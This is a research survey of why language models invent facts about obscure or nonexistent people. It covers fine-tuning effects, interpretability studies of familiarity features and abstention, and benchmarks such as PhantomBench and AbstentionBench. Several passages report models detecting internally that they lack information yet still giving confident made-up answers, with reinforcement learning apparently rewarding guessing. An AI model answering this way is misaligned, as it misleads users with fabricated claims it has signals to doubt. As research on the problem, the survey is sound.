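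Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, trace this idea to two studies from 2024. Gekhman and colleagues found that a model hallucinated more as the share of new facts in its fine-tuning data grew. Kang and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model responds to a question it cannot answer by imitating the responses in its fine-tuning data to other questions it could not answer. A model fine-tuned on confident biographies of people it did not know therefore writes a confident biography when asked about a stranger, and the same finding implies that a model fine-tuned to abstain in such cases should abstain.

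To see what changes inside a model, Dang and colleagues invented people, each with a birth year, a death year, a major and a university. They further pretrained a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on facts about some of these people (the known group) and held back the rest (the unknown group). They then fine-tuned the model to answer questions such as "What major did Darreus Hsiao study?" and tested it on other people from the known group. When all the fine-tuning examples for one attribute were about unknown people, accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half. Accuracy also fell on the other attributes and on a separate set of questions about the real world. Mixing in known examples of the same attribute made the drop smaller, but without them even a small number of unknown examples lowered accuracy a lot.

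Dang and colleagues then measured attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction. They looked at how much weight the model gives to the tokens of the person's name when it produces the first token of its answer. Fine-tuning on unknown facts lowered this weight, and accuracy fell with it. The answer then depends more on the rest of the question, which calls for a major but contains nothing specific to Darreus Hsiao. Their remedy, KnownPatch, adds a small number of known facts near the end of fine-tuning. This restored attention to the name and removed much of the hallucination.

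The model in this experiment made errors about people whose facts it had already learned, so the experiment shows a model failing to use knowledge it has. Applying the result to invented people requires assuming that a model that pays less attention to names in general is also less affected by whether a name is new. This is plausible, but Dang and colleagues did not test it.

Zucchet and colleagues give a reason to doubt that attention is the whole explanation. When they fine-tuned their models on new people, knowledge of the old ones collapsed within the first few hundred steps, before the models had learned much about the new ones, while attention barely changed. They attribute the loss to the feed-forward layers, which seem to store links between names and facts, and they reproduced the main effects in a toy network with no attention. Mixing old biographies back in helped only partly.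 These results need not conflict with those of Dang and colleagues, who fine-tuned a general language model to answer questions, whereas Zucchet and colleagues gave a tiny model more biographies of the kind it was trained on. But the fall in attention that Dang and colleagues found may be one effect of training on unknown facts rather than the general cause of the errors.

If training on facts the model doesn't know teaches it to guess, removing those facts from the examples should reduce guessing. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues tested this in August 2026 in *Stick to What You Know*, using 3,468 ordinary conversations from a public collection. Their method, Recall Rewrite, splits each example answer into single claims and has another model write five questions about each claim. The base model, Qwen 3 4B, answers each question twice. A claim stays if answers to at least two questions support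 it and answers to no more than two questions contradict it. Another model then rewrites the example without the rejected claims, or turns it into a refusal if too little remains. About 79% of the claims that required factual knowledge remained.

Becker and colleagues then asked the fine-tuned models for biographies of 500 real people, many of them obscure, and checked each claim against the person's Wikipedia page.

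| Training | Refusals (of 500) | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| Low-confidence claims removed | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |
| Alibaba's own assistant version | 243 | 6,100 | 60.5% |

The published percentages imply that unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 under ordinary fine-tuning to about 2,000 under Recall Rewrite, but half the supported claims were lost too. Much of the drop comes from the model refusing to answer. It refused almost entirely on subjects that the ordinary model hallucinated about, so the remaining biographies are of easier people, and this alone would raise the share of supported claims. The method in the second row of the table, from earlier work by Wu and colleagues, provides clearer evidence for the role of unknown facts. It removes claims to which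 the base model gives low probability, and it raised the share of supported claims by 9 points with almost no refusals. Training the base model on its own unchecked answers did not help (34.0%), probably because those answers also contained hallucinations.

A refusal is a loss here if the model could have given true facts, as it sometimes could about well-known subjects in a second test, but it is the best possible reply to a question about an invented person. The biographies cannot show whether Recall Rewrite leads the model to refuse in that case, because they cover only real people. Becker and colleagues do, however, also report better refusals on a separate test of unanswerable questions.

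### Error rates on questions about people

PersonQA is OpenAI's own test for facts about real people. *PersonQA Benchmark Reveals Increasing Hallucination Rates in OpenAI Models* (Blockchain.News, 2026) gives hallucination rates of 16% for o1, 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini. The last two are reasoning models from April 2025, which work through a problem in text before they answer. Because o4-mini is smaller than o3, it would be expected to have learned fewer facts, so the article oversimplifies when it takes the figures as a sign that each new model is worse. GPT-4.5, released two months before o3 and o4-mini, had a rate of 19%, according to a table of model-card figures by Puneet Anand.

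The same table gives accuracy, which helps to separate ignorance from guessing. GPT-4.5 answered 78% of the PersonQA questions correctly and o4-mini 36%. If the accuracy and hallucination rates are both shares of all questions, GPT-4.5 left only about 3% without a right or wrong answer, and o4-mini about 16%. So o4-mini abstained more often but still hallucinated far more, because it knew far fewer of the answers. With the same knowledge, it would have had to abstain on about 45% of the questions to match GPT-4.5's error rate.

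OpenAI also reported results on FActScore, a test that asks for biographies and checks them claim by claim, with its *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025). OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* gives rates from 3.7% to 37.7% for seven models. When models could search the web, five of the seven had rates between 1.0% and 5.7%, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. These figures are not comparable with PersonQA's, because a long biography contains many easy claims and PersonQA asks for particular facts.

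The more recent *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, September 2026) tests hallucination on real ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a factual error, instead of on questions about people. OpenAI counts how often the new model makes any error in its reply and how often it repeats the reported one. GPT-6 Astra did substantially better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both measures, especially when it had little time to reason. OpenAI deliberately chose hard conversations, so the rates do not apply to everyday use. Since OpenAI counts only errors, the improvement could come from more knowledge, more abstention or both. The card also includes a small test of whether a model admits ignorance, in which a task requires a web search but the search tool is unavailable. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention that the tool was unavailable ten times as often as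 Astra.

Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview separates abstentions from errors. *Honesty & Hallucinations* summarizes one of its tests, which asks questions in 12 languages about facts from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language. Mythos Preview was wrong on 12.1% of the questions and answered "unsure" on 55.2%, which leaves about a third correct. This test covers obscure facts of every kind about real things, whereas a question about an invented person's career has a false premise. On false-premise questions, Mythos Preview's answers were honest 80.0% of the time, compared with 56.7% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

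## How a model judges whether it knows a name

Training makes a model generally inclined to guess, yet the same chatbot may invent a career for one stranger and admit that it doesn't know another. To find out why, researchers have studied the numbers a model computes while it processes a question, mostly in small open models whose inner workings anyone can inspect. The model first combines the tokens of the name. Second, it registers whether the result is familiar. Third, that familiarity or unfamiliarity leads it to answer or abstain. The evidence for the first two steps is good, but the third is much less dependable and hardly happens in some models.

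### Combining the name

A language model processes text in layers, usually a few dozen. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, the token's state, and every layer adds to those numbers. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens' states into later ones. Feed-forward layers work on one token at a time and consist of thousands of small units called neurons.

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso et al., 2024) traces how Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google, recalls a fact about a named entity. Attention heads in the early layers combine information from the name's tokens into the state of its last token. Heads in later layers extract facts from that state and carry them to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. For "LeBron James", the state at "James" must therefore hold enough information to distinguish him from other people named James.

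For some famous entities, a model's recall depends largely on a single neuron. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, studied 200 popular entities, 48 of them people, in the open model Qwen2.5-7B. They used prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and picked the neuron that responded most strongly and consistently to each name. 99% of these neurons were in the first six of the model's 28 layers. When they reversed the activity of Barack Obama's neuron, a measure of recall about him fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while the measure for Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed this kind of test, including those for 26 of the 48 people.

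Yona and colleagues also replaced the name in a question with "X" and set the neuron to a value typical of the real name. On 109 questions that the model could answer with the name present, the right answer was among the five most likely next tokens 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they used another entity's neuron. The effects were weaker in the other models they tested. Because the method covered only popular entities, it provides little evidence about obscure people.

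Most misspellings of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron, which supports the suspicion that a model may treat a respelled name such as "Albert Einstan" as a typo for the famous one. A partial match may sometimes be enough for a model to treat a name as familiar. "Helen of Troy" and "Troy" share a neuron, though perhaps only because Yona and colleagues measured activity at the last token of each name. An invented person with a famous surname might seem familiar to a model for the same reason, but this is a guess.

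### Features for known and unknown entities

To find out whether a model registers familiarity, Ferrando and colleagues needed a set of known names and a set of unknown ones. They asked Gemma 2 to complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded those with exactly one right answer. The unknown entities were therefore real but obscure, and only the players were people. The definition also leaves out many half-familiar names, which matter a great deal.

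The state of a token in the smaller Gemma 2 model is a list of 2,304 numbers, few of which mean anything on their own. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites this state as a sum of features:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + b

Here x is the state, each d is the direction that belongs to one feature, each a is how active that feature is, and b is a constant. The autoencoder has far more features than the state has numbers, but its training keeps most of them at zero by minimizing

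‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features),

where x̂ is the reconstructed state and λ sets how heavily each active feature counts. Nobody tells the autoencoder what the features should mean. Researchers work that out afterwards from the text that activates them.

For every feature, Ferrando and colleagues calculated a separation score:

s(unknown) = share of unknown entities that activate it − share of known entities that activate it

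In a made-up example, a feature is active on 90% of unknown players and 5% of known ones, so it scores 0.85 for players. If it scores only 0.40 for songs, its overall score is 0.40, because the researchers ranked each feature by its lowest score across the four entity types. To find the best feature for known entities, they reversed the subtraction. Separation between known and unknown entities improved through the early layers and peaked around layer 9 of 26.

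The winning "known" feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the winning "unknown" feature on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine". The result for "Michael Joordan" need not conflict with the finding that some neurons tolerate misspelling, because the models differ, and a model could in principle link a misspelled name to the right person while also detecting the odd spelling. Ferrando and colleagues also tested the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, and these activated the "unknown" features more often.

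### From familiarity to abstention

A feature that tracks familiarity may have no influence on the reply. To test for influence, Ferrando and colleagues steered the assistant version of Gemma 2 on 100 questions about unknown entities, adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the state:

x_new = x + αd

Without steering, the model abstained on some of the questions. Raising the "unknown" feature brought abstention close to 100% for all four types of entity in the smaller model. Raising the "known" feature lowered abstention slightly. In one example, the unsteered model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist, but it made up an answer when the "known" feature was raised.

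These pushes were about twice the length of the state vector, so they could have effects that the feature never has in normal use. Ferrando and colleagues avoided this problem in another experiment by editing the model's weights so that no component could write in the "unknown" direction, and abstentions fell sharply. The larger Gemma 2 model and Llama 3.1 8B gave similar but weaker results. The autoencoders had been built on the base model, yet their features controlled the assistant's replies, which suggests that post-training attached abstention to an existing familiarity signal.

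The same features change how much the model uses the name. Attention heads that extract facts attend more to the name of a known entity than to that of an unknown one. Raising the "unknown" feature reduced this attention even for famous names, and raising the "known" feature increased it. An unfamiliar name may therefore make the model more likely to abstain and, if it answers anyway, have less influence on the answer.

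Asking the model directly was much less informative. When told to answer yes or no to questions such as "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown?", Gemma 2 leaned towards "Yes" for unknown entities, although a user would want "No". Steering changed this only a little.

### Abstention as the default in Claude

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. They built a stand-in for the model out of 30 million features and diagrammed which features raised or lowered the activity of which others on a given prompt. They then checked the diagrams by steering Claude itself.

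The researchers invented a person named Michael Batkin. Without the markers that set up a conversation, Claude continued text as a base model would and completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball". Within a conversation, it replied that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure of that name. Only the format had changed, so an unfamiliar name alone was not enough to make this model decline to answer.

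In the conversation, features related to sports make the model more likely to name a sport, while "can't answer" features make it more likely to apologize. The "can't answer" features are on by default because features that respond to almost any conversation activate them. "Unfamiliar name" features strengthen them, and also seem to be on by default whenever a name appears.

Michael Jordan's name activates features specific to him. These activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group and allow the reply "Basketball". Batkin's name activates no such features, so the "can't answer" group stays active. On this account, the model abstains by default, without having to detect that the name is unfamiliar.

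Steering mostly confirmed the diagram. Raising the "known answer" and "known entity" features made Claude name a seemingly random sport for Batkin, sometimes chess. Lowering the "known answer" features for Jordan sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" instead of an answer.

Raising the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Claude abstain about Jordan, which does not fit this explanation. Perhaps Jordan's own features kept suppressing the default, but Lindsey and colleagues do not establish this. They also had to push the features far beyond their normal activity, and they conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are the successful ones.

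### Familiar names and missing facts

If recognizing a name turns off the default, a model should be most likely to invent an answer when it has seen a name often enough to recognize it but not often enough to have learned the fact in question. Lindsey and colleagues tested this with two real researchers. They asked Claude to name one paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, and it said that it could not confidently do so. When they asked for one by Andrej Karpathy, the computer scientist behind the Orson Kovats test, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a well-known paper that Karpathy did not write.

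For Batson, none of the "known answer" features from the Jordan prompt was active. When the researchers increased their activation, Claude made up an answer, and larger increases had stronger effects. For Karpathy, several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers substantially reduced their activation, Claude abstained. Claude thus made the false attribution to Karpathy, the better-known researcher, because it recognized his name.

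Claude had evidently learned that Karpathy works on deep learning, or it would have had little reason to choose a deep learning paper. It lacked a link between him and a paper he had written, and the features that should have registered this gap responded to his name instead. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's summary for general readers, explains that such errors can occur when Claude recognizes a name but knows nothing else about the person, which is too simple for Karpathy's case.

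This explains much of what happens with real people who are neither famous nor unknown. It fits the false dissertation titles that models gave for Adam Kalai and the wrong universities they gave for Martin Monperrus. Nobody looked inside the models in either case, so the explanation is an inference from Claude's behavior on a handful of prompts. It is still a better explanation than general ignorance, because if ignorance were the cause, we would expect more errors about Batson than about Karpathy.

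### Familiarity is not existence

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, July 2026) tested four sizes of Bielik, an open family of models built for Polish, on many more invented people. The test covered athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 famous names, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented ones in each category. The invented names follow the patterns of Polish names. The prompt for a person was the Polish for "Who is …? Answer in one sentence."

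Brzezinka measured how concentrated the activity of a layer's neurons was at the last token of the question, before any answer had begun. If aᵢ is the activity of neuron i, its share of the total is

pᵢ = aᵢ² / Σⱼ aⱼ²

and one of the two measures is the sum of the squared shares, Σᵢ pᵢ². It equals 1 if a single neuron has all the activity, and 0.001 if 1,000 neurons share it equally. The other measure is the entropy of the same shares. The idea was that a familiar name would produce more concentrated activity.

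The results use AUROC, the chance that a measure puts a randomly chosen famous name and a randomly chosen invented name in the right order. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The better of the two measures scored between 0.95 and 1.00 in every category and at every model size. Choosing the best layer after seeing the results inflates such scores, but even with that advantage, scores with shuffled labels rarely exceeded 0.72. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's state, scored at least 0.99 in nearly every case.

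For athletes, Brzezinka also collected five answers per name from each model, for a total of 2,520. Of these, 840 were about people who do not exist. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, classified 2,517 of the answers as direct assertions, one as hedged, and two as abstentions. Both abstentions came from the largest Bielik model, one about an obscure athlete and one about an invented athlete.

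| Bielik model | Famous vs invented athletes (AUROC) | Famous athletes with five correct answers, strict marking (of 42) | Lenient marking (of 42) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.946 | 0 | 6 |
| 4.5B | 0.984 | 2 | 16 |
| 7B | 0.957 | 10 | 24 |
| 11B | 0.972 | 19 | 33 |

Even the smallest model separated famous names from invented ones, though it never gave five fully correct answers about any famous athlete. The models often identified a famous athlete correctly and then added false achievements, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. Within the famous group, no internal measure reliably distinguished right answers from wrong ones. As with Karpathy, a model's recognition of the name was poor evidence that it knew the facts about the person.

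The results for obscure athletes suggest that the signal tracks familiarity more than existence. The concentration measures separated famous from obscure athletes with an AUROC of 0.97 to 1.00, but obscure from invented athletes with only 0.70 to 0.82. By these measures, a real lower-league player is much closer to an invented person than to Lewandowski. The remaining difference between obscure and invented athletes could come from unusual letter patterns in the invented names, or from slight familiarity with some of the real ones. Some overlap is unavoidable, because real people who appear in no training text leave no more trace in the weights than invented people do.

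A model's internal state apparently reflects more than how prominent a name is. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) kept the wording of questions fixed and changed only the entity. On questions about capitals, an internal measure in Gemma 2 2B detected unknown cases with an AUROC of 0.978, compared with 0.552 for a measure based on the model's output alone. The internal measure still scored 0.96 on a subset where a proxy for the entity's prominence did no better than chance. But the entities were places, and the result does not show that a model can tell an unrecorded person from an imaginary one.

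Gemma-4-12B, a more recent Google model, responded very differently from Bielik to the same prompts. It abstained in all five replies for 24 of the 42 invented athletes, 28 of the obscure ones and 7 of the famous ones. A familiarity signal would produce similar figures for obscure and invented athletes, as seen here. The seven famous athletes on whom Gemma abstained may be famous mainly in Poland, since it gave fully correct answers about only seven athletes in the famous group.

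The instruction to answer in one sentence probably discouraged abstention, and Brzezinka did not test the Bielik models without that instruction or with permission to admit doubt. Gemma's results show that a model can still abstain under this instruction, but not how much of Bielik's behavior the instruction explains.

### Unfamiliar names that still get an answer

In the Karpathy example, the model answers because the name is familiar enough to pass the check. With Bielik's invented athletes, the internal signal is correct, but the models answer anyway. A better check is needed to fix the first kind of error, but even a perfect one would not prevent the second.

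In a follow-up, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) tested whether Bielik was unusual. The study compared the largest models of four families on 240 real and 80 invented Polish entities, again with five answers each. A quarter of the entities were cities and the rest were people.

| Model | Real vs invented (AUROC of a probe) | Abstentions about invented entities (of 400) | Abstentions about real entities (of 1,200) |
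|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik-11B | 0.934 | 0 | 0 |
| PLLuM-12B | 0.903 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.871 | 246 | 533 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.859 | 0 | 0 |

The internal separation between real and invented names was clearest in a model that never abstained. Spelling may explain part of it, since a classifier given only the letters of the names reached 0.786, but the probes did better in all four models. Here they also separated invented names from real ones that few people look up. The probes may have been detecting whether a name had appeared in training rather than whether the entity exists, because every real entity had a Polish Wikipedia page and so had probably appeared in training.

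Gemma's abstentions depended on the type of entity as well as on familiarity. It abstained in 52% to 64% of its replies about real people, depending on their profession, but in only 3% of those about real cities. Ferrando and colleagues found that an older Gemma model similarly declined almost every question about basketball players. Google's models may have learned a general caution about biographies, but it was far from sufficient. Gemma-4-12B was mostly right about only 13 of the 149 real entities that it did answer questions about.

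In Gemma-4-12B, familiarity strongly affects abstention. Brzezinka steered the model along a direction that separates famous athletes from obscure and invented ones. Steering towards "familiar" cut the abstention rate for obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model fluently made up biographies for them. Steering towards "unfamiliar" raised the rate for famous athletes from 24% to 100%. Steering by the same amount in random directions produced garbled text and no abstentions. Because the steering continued throughout the answer, the experiment does not prove that the model's own familiarity signal normally works this way.

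A second direction, in a later layer, was more closely tied to abstention and had little in common with the familiarity direction. Steering against it roughly halved abstentions about the obscure and invented athletes. If the two directions are separate, a model could easily have a good familiarity signal but no mechanism for turning it into "I don't know".

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) report such a gap in Gemma 2 2B. Their questions were mostly about invented places and things, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?" A probe perfectly separated invented entities from real ones, yet the model made up answers to about 70% of the questions. They also took a feature that responds to unrecognized names and amplified it by up to 50 times, but the model abstained no more often.

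That last result shows that a feature can detect unfamiliar names well and still be useless for controlling the reply. Ferrando and colleagues did produce abstentions in the same model by raising an "unknown" feature. But Galeone and colleagues used a different procedure and a feature from layer 22, well after the middle layers where Ferrando and colleagues found the best ones, so their result is not a failed replication.

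Galeone and colleagues suggest a geometric explanation. They measure the cosine of the angle between the direction that detects an invented entity and the direction that promotes abstention. The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, and they found 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees. But Llama 3.2 1B had a similar angle and abstained on all the invented entities, so the angle cannot explain why one model answers and another does not. They built both directions from short lists of opening words, such as "Unfortunately" for detection and "cannot" for abstention. The lists overlap, so the exact cosine depends partly on the choice of words.

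Differences in post-training are a more likely cause. Gemma 2's developers report that they included examples that encourage refusals in order to reduce hallucination, and Lindsey and colleagues attribute Claude's caution to similar training. PLLuM received extra pretraining on Polish text, which made its familiarity signal more sensitive to an entity's popularity, but it still never abstained. Gemma 2 2B had this kind of refusal training but still invented most of its answers about made-up entities such as Norlandia, so such examples are evidently not always enough. Later training can also damage the signal itself. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, found that fine-tuning on invented documents made models more likely to treat unrelated made-up entities as real.

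Reasoning before answering does not necessarily close the gap between detecting a problem with a question and declining to answer it. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) found that reasoning models may detect that a question lacks necessary information and still give a definite answer. Further training with rewards narrowed the gap but did not close it. The study used incomplete questions, not questions about invented people, but the failure is similar because the model answers despite detecting the problem.

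Something else in the model may also push it to comply. *H-Neurons* (2025) found that the activity of fewer than 0.1% of the neurons in the feed-forward layers predicts hallucination. Amplifying these neurons made models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading context and obey harmful instructions. They seem to promote going along with the user, which could outweigh the model's signal that a name is unfamiliar. They appear to originate in pretraining, so post-training would have to counteract them as well as teach the model to abstain.

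These neurons may not form a general hallucination mechanism. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained neuron-based detectors on six subjects in five small models. The detectors' average AUROC was 0.783 on the subject they were trained on but 0.563 on the others, barely better than chance. The study somewhat exaggerates the problem, because it counts any wrong answer as a hallucination and some of its tasks, such as judging the mood of financial news or spotting insecure code, have little to do with recalling facts. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) adds that the original work never directly measured whether different datasets identify the same neurons. A detector trained on general-knowledge questions might therefore miss an invented biography, and the main evidence for a shared tendency to comply is the steering results.

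## How a question can take a person's existence for granted

The Bielik models detected that an invented athlete's name was unfamiliar but still answered the question. How often a model does this depends partly on the question's wording. Suppose a user makes up a historian, Dorothea Varnsley, and asks a chatbot, "Does Dorothea Varnsley exist?" and, in a new conversation, "Where did Dorothea Varnsley take her doctorate?" The model has no facts about her, so it should abstain both times. "I know of no such historian" is a natural reply to the first question. The second asks for a university, so the model has to challenge the question in order to abstain.

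Linguists call an assumption built into a sentence a presupposition. One way to find it is to negate the sentence and see what is still assumed. "Varnsley took her doctorate at Leeds" and "Varnsley did not take her doctorate at Leeds" both imply that Varnsley exists. A question about where she took her doctorate also presupposes that she has one. If the model replies that she never finished her doctorate, it corrects that assumption but still treats her as real.

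Most questions presuppose that the thing they name exists, and usually it does. *What Makes a Good Query?* (2026) therefore counts "Who is the king of France now?" as containing a presupposition but not "Who wrote Pride and Prejudice?", which assumes only that the book exists. This is sensible for ordinary questions, but when the person in a question is invented, the assumption of existence is false. It is also hard to refute. A model can reject "As you know, global warming is a hoax," an example from *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025), because it has learned about the climate. To reject the existence of an invented person such as Varnsley, it has only a lack of information to go on.

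Training probably makes it harder for a model to question whether a person exists, since text that asks about someone usually goes on to give an answer. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) cites a 2024 study of health questions in which models agreed with false claims more often when the questions presupposed them more strongly.

### How PhantomBench works

*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tests the effect of wording using 62,411 names of things that do not exist. Of these, 36,901 are technical terms from medicine, science and law, and 25,510 are entities such as festivals, elections, battles and books.

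They invented terms by replacing half of the words in a real one, sometimes with a blend of two other words. For example, they blended "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", which turned "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". They invented entities by joining a common pattern to rarer words from the same category, as in "Battle for Wagner". They then searched for each name in Dolma, a public collection of 3.4 billion documents, and rejected any name with an exact match. This removed 31,001 of 109,573 candidates. They also removed some of the entities that repeated the same pattern.

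A name missing from Dolma could still be real. Jung and Gonen used a model with Google search to check a sample of 2,260 names. It flagged 104 as existing, but leaving these out hardly changed the results.

They asked four types of question about every name:

- Existence: "Does the term 'X' actually exist?"
- Meaning: "What does 'X' refer to?"
- Date: "When did the event 'X' happen?"
- Place: "Where was the event 'X' held?"

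Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each reply abstained. Abstention here includes admitting ignorance, pointing out a problem with the question, asking for context, and answering about a different name that the user may have meant. The hallucination rate is the share of replies that do not abstain:

HR = replies that do not abstain / all replies

The reply "Yes, that is a real term" therefore counts as a hallucination, just as an invented date does. To check the judge, four people labeled 120 replies, and the judge's labels matched theirs at least as often as theirs matched one another's.

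### Results by type of question

Six small open models answered the whole set. On average they hallucinated on 16.2% of existence questions and 33.4% of meaning questions. Their published rates average 22.0% for dates and 28.7% for places.

Jung and Gonen tested more models on a subset of 1,200 entities. These are some of the hallucination rates:

| Model | Existence | Meaning | Date | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
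| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.4% | 7.9% | 1.3% | 3.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 86.0% | 77.3% | 85.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9.0% | 30.8% | 14.3% | 27.7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low effort | 4.7% | 61.5% | 56.2% | 80.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium effort | 3.9% | 57.7% | 38.0% | 67.5% |

GPT-OSS 20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, shows the largest effect. At low effort, it said fewer than one in 20 of the entities existed when asked directly, yet it gave a location for four in five. The names were the same, so ignorance alone cannot explain the difference. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a commercial model from Google, was about three times as likely to hallucinate on questions about meaning and place as on questions about existence. It also did worse than the older Gemini 3.5 Flash on all four question types.

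Presupposition explains only part of the pattern. "What is X?" assumes less than "When did X happen?", but every model in the table hallucinated more when asked for a meaning than when asked for a date. Jung and Gonen suggest that questions about meaning leave more room for a plausible answer. A model can also work out a meaning from the parts of a name. For example, "levamisole dermatitis" would presumably be a skin inflammation linked to the drug levamisole. Llama 3.1 8B was less likely to supply a date than to accept that the entity existed, perhaps because it had learned to decline requests for specific facts.

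Some of the names also suggest an answer. A model that placed the "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival" in Melbourne would count as hallucinating, though anyone might make the same guess. A surname can hint at someone's nationality but is little help in guessing where they earned a doctorate. Models hallucinated more when names looked more natural, but the correlations were only about 0.2.

The rates also leave out some inventions, because an abstaining reply can contain false statements about something else. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstaining replies and found that 23 made specific claims about related things. Eleven of those 23 (17.2% of all 64) contained something false or nonexistent. When asked about a "Delta Air train crash", Qwen 3 8B said that no such event seemed to be well documented, then invented a 2017 incident in which a derailment near Atlanta's airport grounded a Delta plane.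 A model could decline to describe Varnsley and then give a false account of a real historian with a similar name.

### Larger models

Larger models have usually learned more facts, but they do not reliably abstain more often when they have none. In the Qwen 3 family, the hallucination rate on place questions about invented entities fell from 33.3% in the 1.7-billion-weight model to 16.1% in the 14-billion version, then rose to 43.1% in the 32-billion version. The rate was 3.7% for Llama 3.1 8B and 36.2% for Llama 3.3 70B, although the two did about equally well on existence questions.

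The smaller Llama's low rate looks less impressive beside its performance on real facts. *HalluLens* measures both, using questions about invented things and 5,000 questions answerable from Wikipedia.

| Model | Accepted invented things | Declined real questions | Answered real questions correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.2% | 83.1% | 8.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24.0% | 52.0% | 30.1% |
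| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.9% | 56.8% | 31.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.8% | 20.0% | 39.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 4.1% | 52.6% |

Llama 3.1 8B rarely accepted an invented thing, but it also declined most questions about real ones. The 405B model accepted even fewer invented things and declined fewer questions about real ones, so size can help. But size can't explain why the later of the two 70B models accepted far more invented things and declined far fewer questions about real ones. The reason is probably post-training, which seems to matter at least as much as size.

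Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *AbstentionBench*, using 20 sets of questions that call for abstention for reasons such as missing information or false premises. Increasing the size of Llama models from 8 billion to 405 billion weights made almost no difference to how often they abstained when they should.

Specialist training does not reliably reduce hallucination either. The legal model SaulLM hallucinated on 89.7% of PhantomBench questions about made-up legal terms, compared with 63.8% for its general-purpose counterpart. The medical model MedGemma did better than its counterpart, hallucinating on 47.2% of questions about made-up medical terms, compared with 90.1%.

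### Reasoning before answering

Reasoning models write out their working, which gives them a chance to notice that they know nothing about Varnsley. In PhantomBench, they still hallucinated more than most other models on every type of question except those about existence. Jung and Gonen did not compare them with versions of the same models without reasoning training, so other differences between the models could explain the result.

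Kirichenko and colleagues made that comparison by testing two reasoning models against the ordinary assistants from which developers had built them. Reasoning training lowered abstention by 24% on average. The models' written reasoning often expressed doubt, but their final answers were definite. In one case, a model made up the missing figures in a math problem and solved it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. Few of the questions in either study were about invented things.

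Training rewards may be part of the cause. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, an open series of models, at successive stages of training. Abstention generally improved during the early stages of post-training but fell after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The drop fits the argument that models learn to guess when only right answers earn points.

The evidence is mixed on whether longer reasoning helps a given model. On place questions about entities, GPT-OSS 20B hallucinated in about 80% of replies at low effort, where it finished nearly all of them, and in 67.5% of finished replies at medium effort. But at medium effort it finished only 51.5% of its replies, often reaching the length limit before giving an answer. Its hallucination rate across all the questions at medium effort could therefore be anywhere from about 35% to 83%, depending on how the unfinished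 replies would have ended, so the improvement might be large or might not exist. In AbstentionBench, allowing the reasoning model s1.1 up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning instead of 512 made it more accurate but no better at abstaining, and on some questions worse.

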